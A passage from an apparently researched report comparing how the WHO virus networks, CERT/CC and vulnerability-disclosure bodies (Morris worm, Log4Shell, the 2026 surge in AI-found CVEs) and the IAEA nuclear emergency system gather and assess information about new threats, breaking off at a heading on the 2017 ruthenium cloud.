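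Influenza changes constantly, so the network works year-round. Twice a year its experts meet to recommend which strains manufacturers should put in the next season's vaccines. The same people assess new animal influenza viruses that infect humans. Because staff compare viruses every week, they have a baseline and practised methods when an unusual one appears. Vaccine production also gives governments a reason to keep funding the network in years without a pandemic.

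In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratory network, objecting that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members responded in 2011 with a framework that ties the sharing of influenza viruses with pandemic potential to vaccines and other benefits for the countries that supply them. It does not cover seasonal influenza or coronaviruses. An advisory group of 18 people, drawn from three countries in each WHO region, monitors how the framework works.

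WHO drew on its influenza contacts in March 2003, when a severe pneumonia of unknown cause was spreading through hospitals in Hong Kong, Hanoi and Toronto. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. By 17 March, the head of its influenza programme, Klaus Stöhr, had brought together 11 laboratories in nine countries, several of them already in the influenza network. Their scientists spoke by telephone every day, posted images and test results on a secure website and exchanged patient samples.

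Teams in Hong Kong and Atlanta found a previously unknown coronavirus in about a week. Dutch researchers then showed that it made monkeys ill, and on 16 April, 30 days after the first call, WHO announced that the virus caused the disease, now called severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). By then 13 laboratories in ten countries were taking part.

The SARS network was ad hoc but built largely from parts of a standing network. Many of its scientists already knew one another and knew how to compare results from different laboratories. The network also needed samples from places willing to share them. The outbreak began in Guangdong, China, in November 2002, but China did not report it to WHO until February 2003. The laboratories' month of rapid work therefore started about four months after the first cases.

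### What WHO could not find out in January 2020

Seventeen years later, WHO had far better systems but faced a similar problem. On 31 December 2019 it learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China, and it asked China for details the next day. China replied on 3 January, although the International Health Regulations require an initial reply within 24 hours. The Regulations give WHO no power to enter a country or seize records.

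Chinese laboratories had begun sequencing the genome by then. Attar Cohen and colleagues report that WHO received the first complete sequence on 11 January and that it appeared in a public database a day later. Scientists elsewhere used it almost immediately. The Berlin laboratory of Christian Drosten, who later joined TAG-VE, had already designed a test using knowledge of related viruses, and WHO published the instructions on 13 January. Thailand confirmed an infection in a traveller from Wuhan the same day.

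A genome could not show whether the virus passed easily from person to person or how many patients died. To find out, WHO needed China to tell it when patients had fallen ill, whom they had met and how they had fared. On 14 January, WHO was still repeating the Chinese authorities' finding of no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission. China confirmed such transmission on 20 January, the day a WHO team began a brief visit to Wuhan.

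The Associated Press later obtained recordings of internal WHO meetings from that month, in which officials complained that China was giving them too little information to assess the risk. In public, WHO praised China's openness, possibly because officials feared that they would lose what access they had if they criticized China. But missing information does not explain every delay. An independent panel that reviewed the response for WHO's member states concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared an international emergency on 22 January, eight days before it did.

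On the day WHO classified Omicron, Van Kerkhove said that this "could be" another December 2019 or January 2020 moment, according to a Financial Times report reprinted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Vaccines and Global Health* (2021). She noted that South Africa had presented its findings to WHO that week. WHO had gained an advisory group, written criteria and much more sequencing since the Wuhan outbreak, but these would not have helped much if South Africa had withheld its data, and WHO still cannot compel a state to disclose such evidence.

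### Wider duties and less money

TAG-VE now covers more than COVID-19. WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on Virus Evolution (TAG-VE)* lists the viruses that cause Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), mpox and dengue among the group's first additional priorities. WHO also broadened the work of the reference laboratories in March 2024, when it replaced their network with the Coronavirus Network (CoViNet), which started with 36 laboratories in 21 countries. CoViNet adds expertise in animal health and environmental sampling, and it looks for coronaviruses that have not yet infected people as well as those that have.

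These bodies have less data than in 2021 because many countries have cut routine testing and sequencing. Attar Cohen and colleagues cite an estimate that a country that sequences 0.5% of its cases within 21 days has only a 20% chance of detecting a new variant within the variant's first 100 cases. They warn that doctors may not recognise a more severe variant until it has filled their hospitals.

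The United States, long WHO's largest funder, completed its withdrawal in January 2026. WHO's members had already approved a 2026–2027 budget 21% smaller than first planned, and WHO expected to lose nearly a quarter of its posts by the middle of 2026.

The influenza network has remained intact so far. American officials took part in the February 2026 meeting on vaccine strains, and in April WHO's *Science, surveillance and solidarity* (2026) still listed the United States among the countries with collaborating centres. Van Kerkhove said that funding problems had slightly reduced the exchange of virus samples, but that shipments had resumed.

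The network depends on American funding in other countries as well as on American laboratories. Countries that received influenza funding from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) supplied 71% of the specimens considered at WHO's vaccine meetings. The CDC cut its funding per country by about 75% over ten years, and the number of specimens tested did not fall, which suggests that governments can take over the cost if they have time. Even with this support, only eight of the world's 17 influenza transmission zones sent enough specimens before the vaccine meeting in 2019 for laboratories to identify changed viruses reliably.

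Sudden closures leave no such time. CIDRAP's *Some CDC foreign offices shutting their doors* reports that the CDC has closed its offices in Angola and South Sudan, with Zimbabwe and others to follow. In September, *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (Samantaroy, 2026) described an American plan to stop funding the Pan American Health Organization, which also serves as WHO's regional office for the Americas. Universities and national institutes pay TAG-VE's experts, so WHO could probably still convene them within two days. The cuts are more likely to harm the clinics and laboratories that would supply the experts with evidence.

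## CERT coordination centres and vendor security teams

On 2 November 1988, a program that copied itself from machine to machine began to spread across the Internet. Computer security had no standing network like that of the influenza laboratories, which had compared viruses for half a century before they helped to identify SARS. University researchers stopped the program within days, but they repeated one another's work, and people at many sites did not know which repair to trust. In response, the US government set up the Internet's first coordination centre, a body that links those who find a problem, those who can fix it and those exposed to it.

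### The Morris worm

The program became known as the Morris worm, after the Cornell student who wrote it. It attacked computers running certain versions of Unix, then the most common operating system on the Internet. It got in through flaws in a mail delivery program and in fingerd, a program that gave out information about users. It also guessed passwords and moved between machines configured to trust each other. It destroyed no files, but it copied itself so often that infected machines became very slow. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gives the press estimate of about 6,000 infected machines out of 60,000. A Harvard researcher thought the true number was between 1,000 and 3,000.

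The first reports of the worm came at 9 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday, and most sites had removed it by Friday evening. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, which distributed the affected version of Unix, posted a repair for the mail flaw at about 6 a.m. on Thursday and one for fingerd late that night. They had the source code and knew it well. Several outside Unix experts also happened to be in Berkeley for a workshop. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) credits the analysis to an "old boy network" of computer scientists and attributes little of it to government staff.

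These experts had no agreed way to share what they found. *With Microscope and Tweezers*, a chronology compiled by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recounts that a Berkeley researcher worked out the fingerd attack at about 8 a.m. on Thursday and emailed a colleague, who did not read the message until the crisis was over. The MIT team worked it out again at about 6 p.m. Two other researchers found it at around the same time and passed it on, but nobody noticed. MIT and Berkeley then each reconstructed the worm's full code, finishing within four hours of each other on Friday morning. Nobody had planned this duplication, though two independent analyses can be a useful check on each other.

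Warnings also had to travel over the network that the worm was clogging. At 3:34 a.m. on Thursday someone at Harvard posted an anonymous message with three sound precautions, which took 26 hours to reach MIT. Many sites disconnected themselves for safety, which also cut them off from the repairs. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting fixes and had no Unix expert to choose between them. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory installed a fix for the mail flaw on one machine, but the worm got back in after the machine was reconnected, probably by another route. Nobody could verify who had written a fix or whether it contained malicious code.

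On Thursday evening, Eugene Spafford of Purdue University put the people he had been writing to all day on one mailing list. The MIT team called the list invaluable, but it started more than a day after the worm's release, when Berkeley had already fixed the first flaw and was about to post its fix for the second.

Experts therefore analysed the worm quickly, but communication about it was slow and confused. Conditions also favoured improvisation, because many of the Internet's users knew one another and the people who best understood the vulnerable software were free to study it and publish repairs. Most other manufacturers kept their source code secret, and GAO found that several had still not supplied repairs a month later.

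### Five people in Pittsburgh

Two researchers at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had created the Internet's forerunner, spent 72 hours answering calls and connecting the teams at Berkeley and MIT. According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988*, neither wanted to do it again, and one of them, Bill Scherlis, proposed a permanent team. On 14 November, twelve days after the worm's release, DARPA and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute agreed to create it. Experts at the post-mortem meeting had made a coordination centre the first of their 11 recommendations.

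DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) in December. It reasoned that computers and networks were so varied that "no single organization can be expected to maintain an in-house expertise" in all of them. It said that, as with biological viruses, solutions had to come from an organised community of experts. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) would keep these experts in touch and bring them together in an emergency.

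The centre began with five people and more than 100 specialists on call. By March 1990 it had over 600 contacts and a telephone line staffed day and night, according to Bridge's *CERT* (1990), an article in the institute's magazine. Staff and outside associates judged how serious each report was, then told members what to do. The first emergency call came on the night of DARPA's announcement, from a federal laboratory with an intruder in its computers, and the case took ten days.

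CERT/CC had "no authority", in GAO's words. It could recommend a repair but could not compel a manufacturer to write one or a university to install it. Its officials knew they would have to earn influence by being right. DARPA expected to fund the centre for three to five years, until users valued it enough for other funding to appear.

Other organisations soon formed their own teams, each with its own funding and rules, and the coordination problem recurred between teams. According to FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, differences in language, time zone and convention hampered their work together. A second major attack, the Wank worm, exposed these difficulties in October 1989, and the teams founded FIRST in 1990. Murdoch, the founder of a company that makes information-sharing software, counted 442 members in 90 countries about thirty years after the Morris worm.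 Members must meet set standards, accept inspection and publish their contact details, so a team facing an attack from another country can look up whom to call. The OECD's researchers found it hard to do the same for government crisis advisers.

### From a private report to a public warning

Berkeley's openness also helped intruders. In October 1988 it published a repair for a flaw in a file-transfer program, and anyone who read the repair could work out the flaw. Other manufacturers had not yet fixed their own versions, and over the next two months intruders used the flaw to enter computers at Livermore and at Mitre Corporation, a non-profit research company. Manufacturers risked opening a new hole if they rushed a repair. One told GAO that a single flaw could require about 12 different patches, and that sending a patch to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars.

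Coordinated disclosure is a way of managing this conflict. The finder tells the people who can repair the flaw and keeps it from everyone else until a repair is ready. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) traces one case almost hour by hour. The board was a panel of US officials and company experts that studied major cyber incidents. Log4j is free software that records what a computer system does. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, and developers have built it into thousands of other programs. In 2021 an engineer found a flaw, later known as Log4Shell, that let an attacker take over a machine by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text.

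The process starts with a private report. On 24 November 2021 the engineer, who worked for the Chinese company Alibaba, emailed Apache a description of the flaw, its location in the code and a working demonstration. Someone who finds a flaw but cannot reach the right company, or whose discovery affects many companies, can ask a coordination centre such as CERT/CC to pass the report on.

The report goes to a *vendor security team*, a permanent group at a software maker that handles flaws in the company's products. Staff reproduce the fault, check whether an outsider could exploit it, work out which versions contain it and find the engineers who can repair it. These teams do most of the threat characterization because they know the code. Large companies fund them as a normal business expense. Volunteer projects generally have none, though Apache has a security team that serves its many projects.

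The flaw then needs an *identifier*. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which began in 1999, gives each flaw a number so that people can tell whether they are discussing the same one. Mitre runs the catalogue, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) oversees and pays for it. More than 530 organisations may assign numbers, including Apache, which assigned CVE-2021-44228. The number, like the name of a virus lineage, does not indicate how dangerous the flaw is.

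A *severity score* summarises how dangerous a flaw is. The usual method is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST maintains. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, and each answer carries a weight. Version 3.1, in use in 2021, has eight questions. These are the answers for Log4Shell.

| Question | Answer for Log4Shell | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| From where can someone attack? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
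| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What access must the attacker already have? | None | 0.85 |
| Must a user do something, such as click a link? | No | 0.85 |
| Can the damage spread beyond the flawed component? | Yes | Selects the formula |
| How much secret data could leak? | High | 0.56 |
| How much data could the attacker alter? | High | 0.56 |
| How badly could the attacker disrupt service? | High | 0.56 |

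The first four weights measure how easy the attack is, and their product times 8.22 is 3.89. The last three measure the harm and combine as 1 − (1 − 0.56)³, or 0.915. For a flaw whose damage can spread, the impact is then 7.52 × (0.915 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.915 − 0.02)¹⁵, or about 6.05. The two parts add up to 9.94, and multiplying by 1.08 gives 10.7. The scale stops at 10, so Log4Shell scored 10.0. If the attack had worked only when a user clicked a link, the weight for that question would have been 0.62 and the score 9.6.

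Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database, which the US standards agency NIST runs, gave Log4Shell this score. The calculation is quick because the vendor and the finder have already answered the questions, which is the hard part. But the score describes the flaw in general and, as the review board pointed out, doesn't account for what a particular organisation uses the software for or whether attackers are interested in it.

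While the vendor prepares a repair, or *patch*, those who know about the flaw usually observe an *embargo*, agreeing to keep it secret until a set date. The patch then appears together with an *advisory*, which explains who is at risk and what to do. Apache thought an embargo was impractical because so many people used Log4j, and its developers worked on the patch in public from 29 November. On 9 December a Chinese security company used the social network WeChat to post a partly obscured demonstration of the attack. The board thought the company might have discovered the flaw by studying Apache's draft patch.

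Apache brought its release forward and published the patch and the CVE number on 10 December. Its advisory, the first assessment most users could act on, came 16 days after the private report but only one day after the flaw became public. One technology company later found signs of the attack in its records from 1 December, though they looked like the work of someone testing the engineer's demonstration.

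### Heartbleed and Log4Shell

In the spring of 2014, researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that encrypts the traffic of a large share of websites. The flaw, Heartbleed, let anyone on the Internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords or encryption keys. Google told OpenSSL's developers on 1 April. Codenomicon reported it to Finland's national cyber security centre, which contacted the developers on 7 April. Two discoveries so close together suggested that others might follow, so the developers published a patch and an advisory that day, and the American response teams repeated the warning within about a day. The Finnish centre's call changed the timing of the first assessment. But no coordinator had a list of the servers and devices that ran the affected versions, and an attack left no trace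 in ordinary logs. The official severity score was also a poor guide, because the version of CVSS then in use counted the leak as only a partial loss of secrecy and gave Heartbleed 5.0 out of 10.

For Log4Shell, Apache supplied the repair and CISA did most of the coordination in the United States. CISA issued a statement on 10 December, the day of the patch, and added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. It also drew on the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a new standing group of companies and agencies, whose members sent it 17 analyses days before they published them. On 17 December it used a power that CERT/CC never had, ordering federal civilian agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks. Neither Apache nor CISA knew where Log4j was installed. Apache gives its software away and keeps no customer list, and many organisations had bought products without knowing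 that they contained Log4j.

CISA tried to make up for the missing list by opening a public page of affected products on 13 December. The researcher Kevin Beaumont and the Dutch national centre helped, and many others added to it. Owners still had to search their own systems, and one federal department spent 33,000 hours on the problem. Some software makers already supplied lists of the components in their products, but none of the users of these lists that the review board consulted had found Log4j with one. The organisations that coped best had kept good inventories of their own systems. The network could quickly establish what the flaw was and how severe it was, but thousands of separate owners had to work out whether it affected them.

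Defenders also had far more information than in 1988, when a shortage of messages had caused part of the confusion. Many first heard of the flaw on Twitter, and they soon faced a flood of advice from researchers, vendors, journalists and governments. Researchers then found further flaws in Log4j, and Apache issued new versions on 14, 18 and 28 December, so people who had just finished upgrading had to start again. A coordination centre proved just as useful for sorting through this excess as for making up a shortage. The board found that overwhelmed defenders wanted one trusted source, and several praised CISA for being that source.

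Seven months later, the board still could not say how much harm attackers had done. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, and exploitation seemed lower than many experts had predicted. But few victims were required to report break-ins, and nobody collected the reports centrally. Researchers also scanned for vulnerable machines in ways that looked like attacks. Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second five days after disclosure, and it was hard to tell how many were hostile.

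The Chinese government may have punished Alibaba, the engineer's employer, for his report to Apache. A Chinese rule requires companies to report flaws in their own products to the government within two days, and the government says that Alibaba reported Log4Shell 19 days after the engineer told Apache. Chinese and Western media reported that a ministry then suspended Alibaba from an information-sharing partnership, but the board could not confirm the reason. The board praised the engineer and worried that such penalties would deter others from reporting flaws, much as South African scientists worried that travel bans would deter countries from looking for variants. It also feared that the rule would let China's government exploit flaws before they were fixed.

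### Public money and its withdrawal

Vendors pay for their own security teams, but the shared parts of the system depend heavily on the US government. On 15 April 2025 Mitre warned that its contract to run the CVE catalogue would expire the next day, and CISA extended it at the last moment. If the contract had lapsed, vendors could have kept fixing their products, but they would gradually have lost the common numbers that let a hospital, a scanner maker and a government agency refer to the same flaw. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reports that many experts later criticized the catalogue as a single point of failure.

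Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's work on vulnerabilities, said in August 2026 that the catalogue was now on a sound financial footing (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). The European Union has its own database, but it relies on CVE numbers. Sharing the numbers avoids two competing sets of names, but also means the European database could not easily take over if the numbering stopped.

The US government was less careful with the review board. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The board was valuable because it found out afterwards why a response had been slow, though it had never made first assessments. In the Log4j case, about 80 organisations and individuals voluntarily gave it evidence.

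CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. This affects its speed because people have to read each report and telephone each vendor. By August 2026 its vulnerability team was handling between 360 and 400 cases at a time, which Cerkovnik described as clearly more than it had a year earlier. She was looking for ways to automate some of the sorting so her limited staff could focus on the hardest cases.

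### More flaws than people can check

Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to AI models that search code for flaws, among them Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber. The 66,000 in the title was FIRST's revised forecast for the whole year. O'Flaherty reports that the catalogue had already passed 67,000 entries by mid-September. Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) reports that the year's total had exceeded 100,000 by 18 November.

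Each entry represents a report that someone had to check, and many other reports never become entries. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for an online forum on AI-found flaws that the CVE Program (2026) held in July. Some participants said they were getting at least ten times as many reports as before. They identified triage, deciding which reports are genuine and which matter, as the main bottleneck. Many mentioned burnout. The organisers treated their poll as a trial, and people under strain may have been more likely to attend, but a few participants said that little had changed for them.

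The reports have improved, but triage has not become easier. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub, a site where developers share code, said that inaccurate AI-written reports swamped maintainers in the first four months of 2026. Most later reports were valid, but the false ones were more convincing and took longer to dismiss. At the forum, a Broadcom manager described finding a flaw internally and then receiving reports of it from outsiders months later. An NVIDIA employee had trouble working out which of the company's engineering teams should receive each finding.

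AI-assisted reports also tend to exaggerate severity. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the forum that models did so especially when asked outright for a score. They did better when they answered the CVSS questions one at a time against the written definitions. The questions evidently constrain a model's scoring somewhat, as they do a human analyst's.

Not everyone at the forum accepted that there was a crisis. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that the catalogue exists to name flaws, and that it is growing partly because more organisations are finding and recording them. Only a small fraction of the entries ever require urgent action. Other speakers agreed that the number of flaws attackers use is growing much more slowly than the number researchers publish. This helps a company deciding what to patch much more than it helps a vendor's security team, which must examine a report before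 it can know whether the flaw is one of the few dangerous ones.

Some companies have begun to repair flaws without first assessing whether they are exploitable. Chris Nims of Capital One said that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to repair it. The bank uses AI to write repairs, and reviewers found that about 80% of those he discussed needed no changes. When repair is this quick, the response can come before the threat characterization. This suits a bank that updates its own software continuously, but it would suit a power station much less, because operators may have to shut down equipment to install a patch.

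In April NIST responded to the load by announcing that its database would add analysis only to the most critical flaws, including those in CISA's catalogue of exploited ones (CSO Online, *NIST cuts down CVE analysis amid vulnerability overload*, 2026). NIST had analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but still had a backlog of over 30,000 (CSO Online, 2026). For flaws that NIST doesn't analyse, users must rely more on the vendor's own severity assessment, and a vendor may have reason to play a flaw down. In August NIST asked for ideas on modernising the database, and Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, proposed rebuilding the wider system around CVE.

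CISA has moved in the same direction. It told federal agencies to rank flaws by the real risk to their systems, and it discontinued its weekly bulletin of new flaws on 28 September (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*). Cerkovnik wants security managers to be able to tell their superiors that some flaws will never get a patch.

FIRST's chief executive, Chris Gibson, told Help Net Security that teams with "trusted networks already in place" would cope best in 2026. He leads such a network and offered no comparison with teams outside one. Katie Noble, who runs Intel's product security response and sits on the CVE board, said in August that the existing network's designers had not planned for such an influx and that she did not think it could keep up.

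The CVE programme has started to bring the AI developers into the network by giving OpenAI and Anthropic temporary permission to assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models find in certain software. The companies no longer have to wait for someone else to issue a number, but the software's maintainers, many of them volunteers, must still check and repair each flaw. At the forum, Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation, which supports free software projects, asked organisations that depend on such software to send evidence and proposed patches with their reports.

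## The IAEA and national nuclear emergency centres

On the morning of 28 April 1986, a monitor at the Forsmark nuclear power plant in Sweden detected radioactive contamination on a worker's shoes. Staff searched the plant for a leak and found none. Swedish scientists then worked out from the wind and the mixture of radioactive substances that the source lay in the Soviet Union. That evening Moscow confirmed an accident at the Chernobyl plant in Ukraine, where a reactor had exploded almost three days earlier.

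Nobody outside the Soviet Union could examine the Chernobyl reactor the way anyone with a copy of Log4j could study its flaws. Swedish scientists could measure the fallout that had reached them, but only the Soviet government could find out what had happened inside the plant and how much more might escape. Governments built much of today's nuclear emergency system to get such information from the state that holds it. The system centres on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna that promotes civilian nuclear energy and sets safety standards for it.

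### Two treaties in five months

The IAEA's members adopted two treaties on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The first, the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, took effect a month later, according to the IAEA's page on the treaty. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page on it lists 136 parties.

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to give notice "forthwith" of an accident if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and could cross a border in amounts that could affect safety in another country. The state must tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the quantity and chemical form of the release, the weather, its radiation measurements and the steps it is taking to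 protect people, and update this information as the emergency develops. The list works as a threat characterization form that governments agreed on in advance. Each party names a contact point that is available at all hours, and the IAEA keeps the directory.

The state that had the accident first decides whether the release could matter abroad. If it decides the release could not, reporting is voluntary. The IAEA must pass on what it receives, but the treaty gives it no right to enter a country or seize records. WHO depended just as much on China's disclosures in January 2020.

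The second treaty, the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), deals with surge capacity. A state that needs help may ask any other party for it, directly or through the IAEA. A party that is asked must answer promptly but may refuse. Each party tells the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment it could lend and on what financial terms. The state that asks for help directs the work on its own territory. It also gives the visitors immunity from arrest and lawsuits over their work, lets in their equipment free of duty and takes on most legal claims, unless it has opted out of these last three obligations.

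### The centre in Vienna

The IAEA has handled emergencies since the two treaties, and in 2005 it set up a dedicated Incident and Emergency Centre. The IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Centre* attributes this to the growing use of nuclear technology and growing concern that someone might misuse radioactive material. In 2024 the IAEA reported that the centre had 29 permanent experts, with over 200 more staff on standby for a major emergency.

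States report to the centre through a secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). USIE replaced two older systems in June 2011, during the response to the Fukushima accident, according to World Nuclear News' *New IAEA system to streamline communications*. On 1 January 2024, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck Ishikawa, Japan. Just over an hour later, the centre's duty manager received a message through USIE that the earthquake might have affected six nuclear power plants.

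Most of the centre's cases are much smaller. The IAEA learned of 219 radiation events in 2012, according to its annual report for that year. It took action on 34 and sent field teams for three. One job that year was to recover a radiation source used for cancer treatment from a hospital in Cambodia. These cases give staff regular practice, as seasonal influenza does for WHO's laboratories, although recovering a medical source has little in common with responding to a reactor meltdown.

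The IAEA puts the assistance treaty into practice through the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), a register of the teams and equipment that states are willing to send. The agency rehearses the procedure every year. Harvey describes a three-day exercise in March 2019 in which organisers sent accident scenarios to 39 states, whose authorities practised requesting and offering help.

The largest exercises, called ConvEx-3, take place every three to five years. The most recent, in June 2025, simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant and lasted 36 hours. The IAEA announced that more than 75 countries and ten international organisations, including WHO, would take part (IAEA, 2025). The previous exercise was held in 2021 with the United Arab Emirates (WHO, 2025). The 2025 scenario included radiation monitoring from the air and on the ground under RANET. The NEA's task was to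 survey what governments in countries without the accident decided and recommended. Such governments had contradicted one another in 2011.

When the exercise closed, the IAEA stressed the importance of timely information, accurate forecasts and effective public communication, and promised to compile participants' feedback for a final report. Those three themes were also the purpose of the exercise, so it is hard to tell from them how well anyone performed. Romania had volunteered to be the accident state, so the exercise could test whether contact points answered in the middle of the night, but not what the IAEA would do if a government kept quiet about an accident.

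### Two national centres

National centres, unlike the IAEA, have a direct link to the reactors they watch. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staffs an operations centre in Maryland day and night. Plant operators sort emergencies into four classes, using conditions fixed in advance, such as a loss of power or a rise in radiation. After declaring an emergency, they have 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities and an hour to notify the NRC. For all but the lowest class, they must also switch on a link that sends readings from the plant's computers to the centre. Specialists there can then estimate the reactor's condition without repeatedly telephoning the operators who are trying to control it. Fees from nuclear companies cover nearly all of the NRC's budget, so its readiness depends less on taxpayers than most networks' readiness does.

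France's technical crisis centre, at Fontenay-aux-Roses near Paris, belonged to the Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN) until January 2025, when the government merged the institute with the nuclear regulator. Its experts first assess the three barriers that keep radioactive material in: the metal tubes around the fuel, the reactor's cooling circuit and the containment building. They then forecast how each barrier might fail, how much material could escape and where the wind would carry it. The regulator uses the results to advise the prefect, the state's local representative, who orders people to shelter or leave.

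Both centres have settled in advance who sends which readings and who makes the decision. But their methods need data from the plant, which a centre may not have when it tries to assess a foreign reactor.

### Fukushima as a failure of data

In March 2011 even the Japanese government lacked such data for its own reactors. Its emergency plan relied on a computer program called SPEEDI, the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information. It combined the release from a plant with the weather and terrain to calculate the radiation dose people in each area would receive. Officials would use the results to decide whom to evacuate. The plant had to supply the size and timing of the release, which specialists call the source term. When the tsunami cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi, staff could no longer supply an estimate.

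The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* describes how other sources of information failed at the same time. The earthquake and tsunami disabled most of the local radiation monitors. An emergency centre 5 km from the plant was hard to open because of the damage around it, and rising radiation forced staff to leave within a few days. Planners had prepared for nuclear accidents and natural disasters separately, but not for both together.

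Officials instead judged the danger by the condition of the reactors. The prime minister declared an emergency at 19:03 on 11 March, a little over four hours after the earthquake, and by the next evening the government had widened the evacuation zone in steps from 2 km to 20 km. The government made a usable first assessment within hours, without the forecast its plan depended on. The IAEA later recommended that every country decide beforehand which plant conditions should trigger evacuation, as American operators do with their four classes. It reasoned that computer models may not predict a release quickly or accurately enough.

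A Japanese government inquiry, published by the Cabinet Secretariat, found that neither SPEEDI nor the radiation monitoring had worked as designed. Parliament's inquiry concluded that predictions like SPEEDI's were of limited use for evacuation decisions, and that Japan should strengthen monitoring. A Japanese commentary, *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, re-examined what the program had predicted, when officials received it and how well it matched later measurements. Specialists made some projections from assumed releases, but officials did not base urgent orders on them. Such projections can't give the dose, but they can indicate where a cloud is heading. The direction mattered at Fukushima because most of the material deposited on land fell north-west of the plant, some of it well outside the circular evacuation zone.

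The government took longest to decide on moving people away from contaminated land beyond the 20 km zone, although it already had measurements. From 15 March, monitoring teams found dose rates of a few hundred microsieverts an hour at some places there. Japan had no criterion for such a move, and the government did not set one until 11 April, at 20 millisieverts in the first year. A person outdoors at a steady 200 microsieverts an hour would receive that dose in 100 hours, though actual doses built up more slowly because short-lived substances decayed and buildings gave some shelter. The government designated the affected areas on 22 April, 38 days after the first high readings, and gave residents about a month to leave. A threshold agreed in advance would probably have saved several weeks.

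Japan raised its rating of the accident on the international event scale several times within a month, and each increase worried the public. WHO routinely revises its risk assessments, but a single severity rating leaves little room to explain that the earlier one was provisional.

The IAEA could do little to fill the gaps. Its centre had four roles at the time: exchanging official notifications, providing information, arranging help on request and coordinating international organisations. None included assessing the accident's consequences or forecasting how it might develop. Communication with Japan's contact point, the nuclear regulator, was difficult until the IAEA's director general visited from 17 to 19 March and then posted liaison officers in Tokyo.

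RANET went unused because Japan never invoked the assistance treaty. Other states sent help directly, but Japan had trouble accepting it early on because it had no national arrangements for receiving it. The treaty set the legal terms between governments, but Japan still needed people in Tokyo to decide where foreign teams should go.

Without a common assessment, governments gave their citizens in Japan conflicting advice. On 16 March the NRC recommended that Americans within 50 miles (80 km) of the plant leave, while Japan's evacuation zone was 20 km. The NRC had based its model of the release on assumptions about how badly several reactors were damaged. Its chairman told Congress the same day that a pool of used fuel had lost its water, which later proved wrong. Despite its standing team, rehearsed methods and computer models, the NRC made a serious mistake about a plant from which it received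 no readings.

### The power to forecast, and its limits

Later in 2011, in an action plan on nuclear safety, the IAEA's members gave the agency the role it had lacked, which was to analyse the available information during a nuclear emergency and publish a prognosis of possible scenarios. In 2013 they extended this role to all nuclear and radiological emergencies. The IAEA's *IEC Incident and Emergency Centre* (2020) lists assessment and prognosis as one of five roles, alongside the original four.

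Staff then had to develop methods for the new role. PreventionWeb's *Review of the IAEA emergency assessment and prognosis tools* describes a meeting in late 2016 at which 77 participants from 53 countries examined four computer tools covering the state of a reactor, the danger from other radiation sources, the doses people might receive and the measures that would protect them. The agency had tried the tools in exercises with member states, but it was still finalising them five years after it received the mandate.

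The role does not include the power to collect evidence. Under the action plan, the prognosis should draw on evidence, scientific knowledge and the "capabilities of Member States", so the agency depends on what governments send it. *Update on IAEA EP&R activities* (Stephani, 2019) includes a review with the accident state in the assessment process. This review can catch errors, because the state's own engineers know the plant best, but it also gives a government that wants to play down an accident an early chance to dispute the result. The accident state remains responsible for protecting its people, whatever the agency predicts.

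The IAEA is therefore better able than it was in 2011 to assess what a damaged reactor may do next, provided that the state concerned reports the damage. Six years after Fukushima, it had to deal with a release that no state reported.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

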